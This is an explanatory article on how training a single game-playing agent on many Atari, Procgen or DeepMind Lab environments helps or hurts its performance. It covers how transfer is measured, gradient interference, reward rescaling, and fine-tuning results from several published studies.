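# Positive and negative transfer in multi-task generalist agents

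## What a generalist agent is, and three ways to measure transfer

A generalist agent is one neural network, with one set of weights, that acts in many environments, such as forty Atari games or half a dozen commercial 3D games. A specialist trains on a single environment or one narrow family of them. Deep Q-Networks, an early Atari method that reached human-level scores on a large fraction of the games in 2015, were general in a weaker sense. They used the same learning algorithm for every game but, as Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, needed separate training for each, so nothing learned in one game could help or hurt performance in another.

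When a single network learns many games, training on some can affect its performance on others. Transfer is positive if training on other environments raises an agent's performance on a target environment above that of a comparable agent without that training, and negative if it lowers performance below that level. Both terms compare two agents, so a claim about transfer is incomplete without a description of the second agent.

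### Agents, environments and learning

In the Atari 2600 game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, picks up swimmers and has to surface before the air runs out. An agent can play it through the emulator interface that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. At each step the agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, with the button up or down). Its reward is usually the change in score since the previous frame, and an episode ends when the game does.

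The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. If the agent is a neural network, its weights determine the policy. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which in Seaquest is the final score. A high score doesn't always mean good play. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop without pursuing what a human would consider the point of the game.

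Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The agent plays Seaquest, for example, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that led to higher returns. Behaviour cloning needs no reward. The network trains on recordings of people playing and learns to predict which action the player took at each screen, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes training Google DeepMind's SIMA agent this way. Offline reinforcement learning falls between the two, because it uses recorded play together with its rewards but lets the agent play no further games while it learns.

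Pretraining is any training a network gets before it trains on the target environment. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights, using data from the target environment. For example, an engineer might pretrain a network on forty other Atari games, then fine-tune it on an hour of Seaquest.

None of this requires planning, which means choosing an action by comparing the predicted consequences of the alternatives. Bellemare and colleagues let search programs use the game emulator as a perfect predictor. An exhaustive search of one second of play would still take about 10^75 simulation steps (18 actions at each of 60 frames). A selective search called UCT, which focuses its simulations on the more promising branches, scored 5,132 on Seaquest, against 665 for their best learning agent. An agent without an emulator has to learn its own predictor, called a world model, and a world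 model learned from Seaquest may be useless elsewhere. Planning is domain-bounded if it works only on the states, actions and outcomes of the domain in which the agent learned it.

Four kinds of environment recur in research on transfer. The Arcade Learning Environment gives dozens of Atari games one interface, so the screen size and joystick stay the same while the rules change. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games with program-generated levels and a shared set of 15 actions. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes a first-person 3D world of mazes, fruit gathering and laser tag, built on the Quake III Arena engine. Gato, the generalist agent from *A Generalist Agent* (2022), trained on recordings from 254 DeepMind Lab levels. Commercial 3D games such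 as No Man's Sky and Valheim have richer worlds and do not pause while the agent computes its next move. They were not built to report whether a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction, so researchers use on-screen text or human judges to determine success.

### Putting scores on one scale

Raw scores differ too much between games for anyone to average them. The usual remedy for Atari is the human-normalised score:

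human-normalised score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0% and the reference human gets 100%. For Seaquest, *State-Aware Variational Thompson Sampling for Deep Q-Networks* (2021) lists 68.4 points for random play and 42,054 for the human. An agent that scores 10,000 points therefore gets (10,000 − 68.4) / (42,054 − 68.4), or 23.7%.

The percentage depends greatly on which human sets the scale. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner, who averaged 156 points at Seaquest, compared with 108 for random play. Their best learning agent's 665 points come to 1,160% on that scale but 1.4% on the 2021 scale. Test conditions also vary between studies, but accounting for them would not make these two percentages comparable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses a human expert and takes the absolute value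 of the denominator. Without the absolute value, any improvement over random play would count as a loss whenever the human scored worse than random play, as the beginner did at Boxing (−2 against −1).

Games that are easy for reinforcement learning, such as Boxing and Breakout, also inflate the plain mean, according to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026). The reference scores for Boxing in the 2021 table are 12.1 for the human and 0.1 for random play, so an agent that scores 100 gets 833%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean instead, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

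Suppose an agent plays eight games once each and gets these human-normalized scores: 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 833%. The mean is 136%, though the agent beats the human at only one game. The interquartile mean is (20 + 30 + 40 + 60) / 4 = 37.5%. The median is close to that, at 35%, but it would not change if the three lowest scores all fell to zero, whereas the interquartile mean would drop to 32.5%.

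The interquartile mean can hide negative transfer confined to a few games. It leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, so if a generalist collapses on the two games where it was already weakest, the mean does not change. The drop is visible only in the scores for individual games.

Cobbe and colleagues normalize Procgen scores without a human baseline. For each game, they subtract a fixed minimum return and divide by the difference between a fixed maximum and that minimum, which puts nearly every score between 0 and 1. They then report the plain mean across games, reasoning that they designed the games to be of similar difficulty.

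### The three comparisons

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, formally measure transfer for classifiers as the error on the target after learning with data from other sources, minus the error of the same algorithm without those data. A positive difference means the other data increased the error, which is negative transfer. Higher game scores are better, so for them a negative difference is negative transfer. There are three ways to measure transfer in games, depending on which two agents are compared. S(A, e) denotes the score of agent A on environment e.

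The joint-training comparison uses an environment that both agents trained on:

T_joint(e) = S(generalist, e) − S(specialist on e, e)

If it is negative for Seaquest, a player who cares only about Seaquest should train a specialist.

The zero-shot comparison uses a held-out environment, one that the generalist's training excluded, and allows no further training on it. It needs two reference points, a floor and a specialist:

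T_floor(e) = S(generalist trained without e, e) − S(floor, e)

T_gap(e) = S(generalist trained without e, e) − S(specialist on e, e)

Only T_floor can establish transfer. The specialist has trained on the target game and the generalist has not, so a negative T_gap shows only that training on other games is a poor substitute for training on the target. The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of floor, and random play is easy to beat. In Bellemare and colleagues' Seaquest tests, random play averaged 108 points, repeating the best single action for the whole game scored 160, and a policy that repeated one action 95% of the time scored 451. A held-out agent that scored 300 would beat random play but lose to the policy that repeated one action 95% of the time.

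The fine-tuning comparison gives two networks the same k units of data from the target. One network starts from pretrained weights and the other from random weights:

T_fine(e, k) = S(pretrained, e, k) − S(from scratch, e, k)

This is a curve in k, and different studies report different features of it. The survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists jumpstart performance (how well the agent does at the start), asymptotic performance (how well it does in the end), and time to threshold (how much training it needs to reach a set score). *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores the time spent training on source tasks, from strong transfer, which counts it. Comparing at equal k follows the weak convention, so pretraining that helps by this measure may still require more total training than starting from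 scratch for someone who wants to play only one game and has to do the pretraining first.

### One agent, opposite signs

The numbers in this example are invented. A network trains on forty Atari games, including Seaquest, while Space Invaders is held out. Scores are human-normalised percentages.

| Comparison | Agent trained on the other games | Agent without that training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
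| Joint training, Seaquest | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Zero-shot, Space Invaders, floor of random play | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Fine-tuning, Space Invaders, 1 million frames | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Fine-tuning, Space Invaders, 200 million frames | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The same network shows negative transfer in joint training and positive transfer in fine-tuning because the two settings place different demands on it and on the single-game network it is compared with. In joint training, it has to keep forty games in one set of weights, while the single-game network has plenty of Seaquest data and only that game to learn. In fine-tuning, it no longer has to retain the forty games, while the single-game network has to learn even that objects move and that the button fires from only a million frames. With 200 million frames, the single-game network learns all of this and the advantage disappears, so a researcher who looked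 only at final scores would record no transfer.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. Single-game specialists outperformed their multi-game agents on the training games, but every pretraining method they tried beat their from-scratch baseline when agents were given 1% of the recorded data from a new game.

### Interference, forgetting and low scores on new games

Negative transfer is an outcome, and interference is one possible cause of it. Interference is the harm that tasks do one another while a single network learns them together, for instance when an update that improves play in Seaquest worsens play in Boxing. A generalist may still beat its specialists despite some interference, because the help from other games outweighs the harm. Negative transfer can also occur without interference. Zhang and colleagues list noisy source data and a badly fitted source model among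 its causes, and either could give a network a poor starting point for fine-tuning even if it had learned only one earlier game.

Forgetting is a loss of performance over time within one network, so measuring it doesn't require a second agent. Suppose the invented generalist's score on Seaquest falls from 60% to 10% after fine-tuning on Space Invaders. That drop of 50 percentage points is forgetting, but the generalist's early advantage on Space Invaders is still positive transfer.

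A low score on a held-out game is the easiest of these to misread, because it does not by itself establish negative transfer. In the zero-shot comparison, negative transfer requires a score below what the agent could have got with no training. The invented agent's 4% on Space Invaders is far below a specialist's 80%, but it is above that level.

### What else can produce the difference

A gap between two agents measures transfer only if the agents are otherwise alike, and they often are not.

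A generalist with a bigger network than its specialists may outperform them because of its size rather than its training on other games. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks learned Procgen games faster and generalised better, while a small network that researchers often use on Atari almost completely failed to train. Network design can also differ between the generalist and the specialists. For C51, a variant of Deep Q-Networks, Lee and colleagues used a standard network in the single-game experiments and a different one, chosen through a search over settings, in the multi-game experiments.

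The amount of target data can also differ. If a generalist and a Seaquest specialist each get 200 million frames, and the generalist divides its frames evenly over forty games, it sees five million frames of Seaquest. If it plays Seaquest worse than the specialist, the entire deficit may be due to having less Seaquest data. Machado and colleagues recommend counting frames, including skipped ones, rather than episodes, because in many games a better player survives longer and so collects more data per episode.

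A weak from-scratch baseline makes pretraining look more helpful than it is. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires comparing the same algorithm with and without the source data. Lee and colleagues trained only one method from scratch on the new games, an offline algorithm called conservative Q-learning, so their comparison isolates the effect of pretraining only for that algorithm. Their best pretrained agent was a decision transformer, a network that predicts returns and actions as a sequence. Its lead over the same baseline combines the effects of pretraining and a different method.

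Pretrained encoders, the parts of a network that turn images into features, can contain knowledge of a game that the experimenters believe they have held out. Abi Raad and colleagues report that in some of their held-out tests, the encoders had already trained on images from the held-out environment, but they had not trained on images from Goat Simulator 3.

The last thing to check is the number of seeds, meaning independent training runs from different random starting points. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on a 26-game Atari benchmark. They found that estimating a median score reliably takes about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought sufficient. Most studies of this kind use between 3 and 10. Transfer is even harder to measure because it is the difference between two noisy scores. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference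 has one of about 7, so a gain of 4 points could not be distinguished from noise. Lee and colleagues evaluated a single training seed because of the cost, and Abi Raad and colleagues ran three for their main agent but only one for each of the agents they compared it with.

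## Interference: why training on many games at once can lower scores

Games such as Seaquest and Boxing can interfere with each other because a generalist uses the same weights for both. The harm can come from the direction of the updates, their size, too few weights, or tasks that require different actions on the same screen.

### Conflicting gradients

For each game, the learning algorithm computes a gradient, which here means the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve performance fastest. Joint training adds the gradients from all the games and moves the weights in the direction of the sum. Suppose a network has only two weights, the gradient for Seaquest is (4, 1), and the gradient for Boxing is (−2, 1). Increasing the second weight slightly would improve performance on both games, but increasing the first would improve performance on Seaquest and reduce it on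 Boxing.

Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. It is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths:

(4 × −2 + 1 × 1) / (√17 × √5) = −7 / 9.22 ≈ −0.76

A negative value means the gradients conflict. The joint step follows their sum, (2, 2). For a small step, a game's performance changes in proportion to the dot product of its gradient and the step. This gives 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10 for Seaquest and −2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = −2 for Boxing, so the joint step improves Seaquest and makes Boxing worse. A network trained on Boxing alone would have stepped along (−2, 1) and gained 5.

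Boxing loses because its gradient is the shorter one. At a cosine of −0.76, a game gets worse whenever its gradient is less than 0.76 times as long as the other game's. Changing the length of the Seaquest gradient therefore changes what happens to Boxing:

| Joint update | Step | Effect on Seaquest | Effect on Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 2) | +10 | −2 |
| Seaquest gradient ten times as long | (38, 11) | +163 | −65 |
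| Seaquest gradient half as long | (0, 1.5) | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Gradient surgery | (0.85, 3.81) | +7.2 | +2.1 |

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with gradient surgery, also known as PCGrad, among others. Gradient surgery removes the part of each gradient that points against the other before adding them. In this example, both games then improve. But the calculation covers only one step from the current weights. Two games whose gradients conflict now may stop conflicting later in training, and there may well be weights that work well for both.

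### Unequal rewards

The size of a gradient depends heavily on the size of the rewards. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) uses an actor-critic method, which learns a policy together with a prediction of the return. The updates to both grow in proportion to the return. Boxing scores stop at 100, while a good Seaquest player collects tens of thousands of points. With raw scores as rewards, the Seaquest updates would tend to outweigh the Boxing updates in most cases where they conflict, even if the researcher cares equally about both games.

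The usual remedy was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1, but this changes what the agent learns to do. In a game with no negative rewards, it learns to collect rewards as often as possible, regardless of their size. Clipping also leaves much of the imbalance in place, because a game that gives a reward every second still produces larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute. And returns rise as the agent improves, so a game it already plays well produces larger updates than one it has barely begun to learn. This means nobody can choose the right scale for each game before training starts.

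PopArt adjusts the scale of returns during training. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game, and the network learns to predict (return − μ) / σ instead of the return itself. Suppose returns have a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 200 in one game, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in another. A return of 2,600 in the first game and a return of 12 in the second both become 0.5, so neither dominates the update. Hessel and colleagues saw a similar gap between real games, with the running mean passing 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never exceeding 15 in Bowling.

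Because μ and σ keep changing, the same network output would soon stand for a different return. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights w and bias b of the last layer whenever the statistics change to μ′ and σ′:

w′ = (σ / σ′) w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′

In the second game, an output of 0.5 stands for a return of 4 × 0.5 + 10 = 12. If the mean rises to 12 and the standard deviation to 5, the adjusted layer outputs 0 for the same screen, which still stands for a return of 5 × 0 + 12 = 12.

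Rescaling the gradients doesn't change their directions. If the Seaquest and Boxing gradients both had length 1, each game would improve by 0.24 per joint step, compared with 1 for a step along its own gradient. The agent wouldn't get worse at either game, but it would learn both slowly.

### Too few weights, and identical observations

A network can also be too small for any setting of its weights to play all the games well. Better updates can then only change which games it plays badly. In practice, the effects of limited capacity are hard to distinguish from those of gradient conflict, because a larger network may also reduce interference between the updates for different games.

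Extra capacity doesn't help when two tasks give the agent the same observation but require different actions. *Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small world of four rooms. The agent's first observation is the same in both tasks, but it has to reach the room below it in one and the room to its left in the other. Suppose moving down is worth 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, and the reverse for moving left. A network trained equally on both tasks, with a squared error and no task label, will learn to predict 0.5 for each move and have no basis for choosing between them. Extra data doesn't help either, since it contains the same observation and action with different rewards.

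Kessler and colleagues use "interference" only for this kind of incompatibility, a narrower sense than the one used here. They also demonstrate it outside games, with images that each contain two handwritten digits. A network first learned to name the top-left digit and then the bottom-right one. With a single output layer, it forgot almost everything about the first task, even when the researchers added established methods for preventing forgetting. Giving each task its own output layer solved the problem. A task label would also work. Where no label is available, their agent, OWL, tries its output layers during play and favours those that bring more reward.

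Different Atari games rarely cause this problem, because a network can distinguish Seaquest from Boxing by the screen image. The problem is more likely when many tasks share the same visual environment.

### Opposite results on Atari and DeepMind Lab

In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained agents on two very different collections of tasks, 57 Atari games and 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, with each agent learning all the tasks in one collection. IMPALA runs many copies of an agent in parallel, with a fixed number assigned to each task. The copies send their recorded play to a central learner, which updates one network and sends the new weights back. By the time a recording arrives, the learner's policy may be several updates ahead of the policy that produced it, so a correction called V-trace reweights the data. The network received no label identifying the task.

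On Atari, the joint agent did much worse than the specialists. It reached a mean human-normalised score of 176.9% and a median of 59.7%, while specialists with the same deep network design reached a mean of 957.6%. Lack of data does not explain the gap, because the joint agent trained for 200 million frames per game, the same as each specialist, or 11.4 billion in total. Poor tuning does not explain it either, because the joint agent used population-based training, which ran 24 copies and carried forward the settings that worked best, while the specialists used one fixed set.

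The joint agent scored lower than the specialists on 48 of the 57 games, so a few huge specialist scores can't account for the whole difference. It scored higher on eight games and tied at zero on Montezuma's Revenge. On Breakout it scored 36, against 787 for the specialist, and on Seaquest 845 against 1,753. The gap on Boxing was small, at 97 against 100. On Freeway and Enduro, the specialists scored zero, while the joint agent scored 21 and 971. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, and behaviour learned in other games may have been enough to lead the joint agent to its first rewards.

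On DeepMind Lab, by contrast, the joint agent scored higher than the specialists, averaging 46.5% against their 44.5% over the 30 tasks, with each score capped at 100%. Population-based training raised the joint agent to 49.4%, the figure the researchers emphasise, but the specialists were not trained this way. The like-for-like lead is therefore two percentage points, and each figure is the best result from a search over settings, so the average alone is weak evidence of positive transfer.

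The scores on individual tasks are better evidence, although they come from the more heavily tuned joint agent. That agent beat the specialists on 19 tasks, lost on eight and tied on three. It did better on all four language tasks and all eight exploration tasks. In one language task, where the agent must select a described object, it scored 593 against the specialist's 325. It did worse on all three tasks set in natural-looking terrain.

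Every DeepMind Lab task has the same first-person camera, physics and movement controls. Turning left has the same effect in a maze as in a laser-tag arena, so an update that helps the agent recognise a wall or approach an object will probably help in most tasks. Atari games share a screen size and a joystick, but their images and the effects of their controls have little in common. For example, the button fires a torpedo in Seaquest and makes the explorer jump in Montezuma's Revenge. If shared structure makes gradients point in similar directions, the joint agent should gain most where tasks resemble each other. Its losses on natural terrain fit this explanation. But the two collections also differ in their rewards, and Espeholt and colleagues did not vary the two factors separately.

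Hessel and colleagues partly tested the effect of unequal rewards by adding PopArt to IMPALA and training on the same 57 Atari games. The median score rose from 59.7% to 110.7%. Without reward clipping, the original agent's median fell to 0.3%, meaning it learned almost nothing on at least half the games, while the PopArt agent still reached 107.0%. PopArt also gives each game its own value output, which adds some capacity, so the researchers trained another agent with separate outputs and no rescaling. That agent did slightly worse than the original. The gain therefore came from the rescaling, which means unequal rewards had caused much of the original agent's poor performance on Atari.

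They did not cause all of it. A median of 110.7% is still well below the 187% that Espeholt and colleagues list for specialists trained with another algorithm, Reactor. Unequal rewards also affected DeepMind Lab, where PopArt raised the average on the training tasks from 60.6% to 73.5%. (Hessel and colleagues gave both agents a larger set of actions, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

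### Interference within one game

All of these comparisons treat a game as one task. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* that parts of the same game can interfere with each other. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a series of rooms, their agent quickly reached 6,600 points and then made no progress, even with much more training. In what they called the Memento experiment, they trained a second copy of the network that began every episode where the first had got stuck, and it reached as many as 14,500 points. A new network with random weights also got past that point when it started from there.

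The two networks have separate weights, so training the second on later rooms cannot damage the first network's play in earlier ones. According to Fedus and colleagues, the first agent's stored experience already included positions beyond the plateau, so exploration was not the obstacle. The agent could not learn from those positions without getting worse at the earlier rooms.

They repeated the experiment across the Atari collection with Rainbow, an improved version of Deep Q-Networks. This time the second network started from where the first had achieved its highest score. Scores improved on 75% of the games, with a median gain of 25%. Doubling the training time of a single network gave a median gain of only 3.3%, and doubling its capacity gave 7.4%. These controls do not rule out the possibility that some of the gain comes from more concentrated practice, since the second network spends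 all its time on the later part of the game, while an ordinary agent has to play through the earlier part to get there.

Fedus and colleagues avoided this problem with a separate measurement. They divided games into segments by current score, trained the network on one segment, and checked how its prediction errors changed on the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on all the rest. Breakout also showed strong interference, although its screen changes little during play. In Pong, where the second network had brought no significant improvement, training on one segment usually reduced the errors on all segments. Qbert behaved much like Pong, except that training on later segments worsened predictions for the opening.

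A game is a convenient unit for organising experiments but not a natural boundary between tasks. Two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge can differ more in what they require of the weights than two mazes in DeepMind Lab. A specialist already suffers interference between the parts of its own game, so T_joint, which compares a generalist with specialists, measures only the net effect of adding other games. A generalist that matches its specialists may still suffer serious interference that the specialists share.

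### Larger value networks

Doubling Rainbow's capacity brought only a small benefit, but Nauman and colleagues found that size can matter a great deal if the network is suitable. Their method, BRC, trains a value network, which predicts the return from each action, with up to about a billion weights. Normalisation layers and shortcut connections keep the large network stable. The network receives a learned code for each task and predicts a probability for each of 101 possible return levels instead of a single number. BRC also divides the rewards in each task by the largest return seen so far, so like PopArt it relies on a form of rescaling.

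Most of their tests use simulated robots. On nine movement tasks for one humanoid robot, ordinary networks got worse as they grew, while the BRC networks improved. The share of conflicting gradients fell with network size, even for single-task agents, which is consistent with interference also occurring within a task. Single-task performance levelled off at around 64 million weights, but the joint agent was still improving beyond 250 million. In runs that trained on three, six or nine of the tasks, joint training produced positive transfer: scores on the three tasks included in every run rose with the number of tasks, most clearly in the largest networks.

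The Atari results are less clear. Nauman and colleagues used 26 games and much less play than the IMPALA experiments. The joint agent's mean human-normalised score was 84.9%, against 66.7% for specialists trained with the same method, but Boxing accounts for about four fifths of that difference. The Boxing specialist scored −0.1 and the joint agent 45.1, or 375% on the human-normalised scale. Without Boxing, the means would be about 73% for the joint agent and 69% for the specialists.

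The joint agent scored lower than the specialists on 14 games and higher on 11. Some of the losses were large, with scores falling from 960 to 105 on Bank Heist and from 3,644 to 1,184 on Kangaroo. The result on Ms. Pac-Man is uncertain because the specialist's listed score of 6,310.5 is identical to its score on Kung-Fu Master and inconsistent with the reported mean, which implies a score of about 1,640, close to the joint agent's 1,682.

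Larger and better-regularised networks have reduced interference, and on related robot tasks they have made joint training an advantage, but they have not removed negative transfer between unlike games. Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish when tasks help each other. Tasks that shared a robot body usually helped each other. Some collections with several kinds of body also benefited from joint training. In the others, the joint agent still learned, but slightly more slowly.

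## Transfer through fine-tuning: the large Atari studies

A network fine-tuned on a new game no longer has to keep playing the old ones, so interference matters less. The main question is whether its earlier training helps it learn the new game faster. Since 2015, researchers have tested this with collections of up to 50 Atari games and found results ranging from large gains to almost no effect.

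### Actor-Mimic (2015)

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to imitate a set of specialists. Each specialist was a Deep Q-Network, which estimates the return that would follow from each action (the action's Q-value). Returns differ so much between games that the researchers found it hard to train one network to copy the Q-values directly. They converted them to action probabilities instead:

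π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / τ)

The sum runs over the actions a′ available in situation s, and τ is a constant, here 1. Q-values of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 73% and 27%, as do Q-values of 102 and 101. The student network learned to match these probabilities. In a second version, it also had to learn internal features from which a small extra network could predict the specialist's features.

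For the transfer test, the student trained on 13 source games for 4 million frames each. (Longer training on the source games made transfer worse, probably because the student overfitted to them.) The researchers then removed its last layer and trained the rest as an ordinary Deep Q-Network on a new game. They compared it with a network of the same design trained the same way from random weights.

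| New game | Frames of training | Random start | Student of action probabilities | Student of probabilities and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 million | 29 | 216 | 154 |
| Breakout | 10 million | 259 | 311 | 226 |
| Star Gunner | 3 million | 928 | 978 | 18,111 |
| Star Gunner | 10 million | 45,322 | 53,642 | 56,839 |
| Video Pinball | 3 million | 6,780 | 95,949 | 21,341 |
| Video Pinball | 10 million | 11,893 | 123,337 | 26,379 |
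| Robotank | 3 million | 9.8 | 11.0 | 13.9 |
| Robotank | 10 million | 34.0 | 23.0 | 23.3 |

Pretraining gave large early gains in Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the gains in Breakout and Video Pinball came from Pong, one of the source games. All three games require the player to stop a ball from leaving the screen, so features that detect the ball in Pong would probably need little adjustment. They did not test this by pretraining without Pong.

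In Robotank, pretraining slowed learning. The player controls a tank turret in a first-person 3D view, which none of the source games had, so the researchers suggest that pretraining provided no useful knowledge. That would explain a lack of benefit but not the final deficit of 11 points, so something in the pretrained weights must have interfered with learning. Whether transfer appears positive or negative also depends on when the comparison stops, since both students were slightly ahead at 3 million frames and behind from 5 million onwards.

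Results were weaker in the other three games. In Road Runner, the students' early lead disappeared by 10 million frames. In Gopher, they started ahead and finished behind, although the scores fluctuated considerably. In Krull, every network, whatever its starting weights, learned to die in the first part of the game to reach a spiderweb where random jumping earned a lot of points.

Each score in the table averages four rounds of testing, not four separate training runs, and some scores are very noisy. One student's Video Pinball score fell from 143,729 at 4 million frames to 57,114 at 5 million. Even so, its lowest score from 3 million frames on was 34,908, while the randomly initialized network never exceeded 11,893.

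According to Parisotto and colleagues, pretraining saved up to 5 million frames in each of the three successful games, or about four days on one graphics card. This doesn't count the pretraining itself, in which the student used 52 million frames of source games after the 13 specialists had been trained. For a single new game, starting from scratch would have taken much less training overall.

### Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022)

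Lee and colleagues worked entirely from recordings of Deep Q-Networks learning each game, from their first, poor episodes to their best. The recordings contained 100 million steps for each of 41 games, or 4.1 billion in total. Behaviour cloning on this data would copy the bad play along with the good. The decision transformer also learns how each stretch of play turned out, so it can be asked for only the good play.

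The network sees four steps of play at a time. It receives each step as 36 small patches of the screen, followed by the return the player went on to collect, the action and the reward, which makes 39 items per step. It learns to predict the return from everything before it, and the action from those same items plus the return. This teaches it what returns players tend to get from a given position, and what they did there when they got a particular return.

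When the trained agent plays, the future return is unknown, so the agent has to pick a target. The network first gives a probability P(R) to each possible return R, in whole numbers from −20 to 100. (Lee and colleagues clip rewards to between −1 and 1, which keeps most returns within this range.) The agent then shifts these probabilities towards high returns:

P′(R) ∝ P(R) × exp(10 × (R + 20) / 120)

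Suppose the network gives a return of 10 a probability of 90% and a return of 40 a probability of 10%. The exponential factors are about 12 and 148, so the probability of drawing 40 rises to about 58%. A return of 100 with an initial probability of one in a million would still be drawn less than once in a thousand tries. At every step, the agent draws a return from the shifted probabilities, then draws an action from the action probabilities the network predicts for that return.

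The agent imitates what successful players did in similar positions. This isn't planning in the sense used here, because the network doesn't predict the next screen and the agent doesn't compare what would happen after different actions. It still scored higher than plain imitation (behaviour cloning) on 31 of the 41 games.

The largest network, with 200 million weights, reached an interquartile mean of 126% of human performance on the training games. This was higher than the 101% for the recordings it learned from, but lower than the scores of agents specialized in a single game.

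For the transfer test, Lee and colleagues held out five games: Alien and Ms. Pac-Man (mazes), Pong (ball tracking), and Space Invaders and Star Gunner (shooting). For each game, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 1% of that game's recorded data. They give the amount as 1 million steps in one place and roughly 500,000 in another. The decision transformer did best, and its scores after fine-tuning rose with network size.

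These results are weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because the only agent in the study trained from scratch used conservative Q-learning (CQL) rather than a decision transformer. This also makes the trend with size harder to interpret, since a larger decision transformer might learn more from 1% of the data even without pretraining.

Pretraining improved CQL, but CQL was a weak method in these experiments, and its scores after fine-tuning fell sharply in the larger networks. Lee and colleagues repeated training for only one agent, the 40-million-weight decision transformer. Its scores on the training games had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over five runs, but this figure is a poor guide to the noise in scores after fine-tuning on five new games.

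### Scaled Q-learning (2022)

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2022) supplied a better baseline. It introduced scaled Q-learning, a version of CQL that works in large networks. CQL learns Q-values from recordings and lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain. An agent that only learns from recordings can't correct overestimates by trying those actions.

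The researchers traced CQL's poor scaling largely to the image-processing network that Lee and colleagues had used. With a modified ResNet, a standard design from image recognition, performance rose with size. They also made the network predict probabilities for 51 possible return levels (BRC later used 101). This raised the median score on the training games from 59.5% to 98.9%, and they suspect it does so by reducing the imbalance between games with large and small returns. Finally, they scaled the feature vector to a fixed length, which made training more stable.

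The final agent learned 40 games with up to 80 million weights. Its interquartile mean was 114.1%, against 111.8% for the 200-million-weight decision transformer. When both learned from only the first fifth of each recording, where the play was mostly poor, the gap was much larger, at 77.8% against 30.6%. Imitation is limited by the quality of the play it copies, while Q-learning can combine good moments from different episodes.

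For fine-tuning, the researchers used the same five held-out games and 1% of the data. On average, the pretrained agent scored 45% higher than scaled Q-learning trained from scratch. This is much better evidence of positive transfer than the earlier comparison, because both agents used the same algorithm and network. But it comes from only five games, and the main experiments used one seed. The pretrained Q-learning agent also outscored a decision transformer trained from scratch on the new games, a baseline that Lee and colleagues had left out.

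Fine-tuning started from the pretrained visual encoder, but the layers that turn its features into Q-values started from random weights. The 45% gain therefore shows that features learned from 40 games are useful in a new one. Anything the agent had learned about choosing actions could have contributed only by shaping those features.

An agent can also provide useful features even if it plays some of its training games poorly. The 40-game agent scored 414 on Seaquest. A smaller network that learned six games, including Seaquest, scored 3,694, although the two agents scored nearly the same on Asterix, Breakout and Qbert. Interference from the other games may have lowered the 40-game agent's score, but the six-game agent also had more training per game.

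The researchers then let the agent learn from its own play instead of recordings. They began with altered versions of three training games: Breakout with most of its bricks hidden, Freeway with more and faster traffic, and Hero starting at level 5. After 3 million frames, the pretrained agent did much better than the same agent trained from scratch. It also beat a single-game Deep Q-Network that had practiced about 16 times as much.

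Space Invaders was the only new game they tried in this way, and none of the pretrained encoders worked well on it. They suspect exploration was the difficulty. Recordings already contain actions that lead to points, but an agent with newly randomised decision layers has to find such actions itself, however well its encoder represents the screen.

### Little difference in a smaller study (2022)

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, got a much less encouraging result. They pretrained agents on up to ten Atari games, then fine-tuned them for 100,000 steps on each of five others: Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Overall, the pretrained agents did about as well as agents trained from scratch. The study used ten runs per game, far more than the larger studies did.

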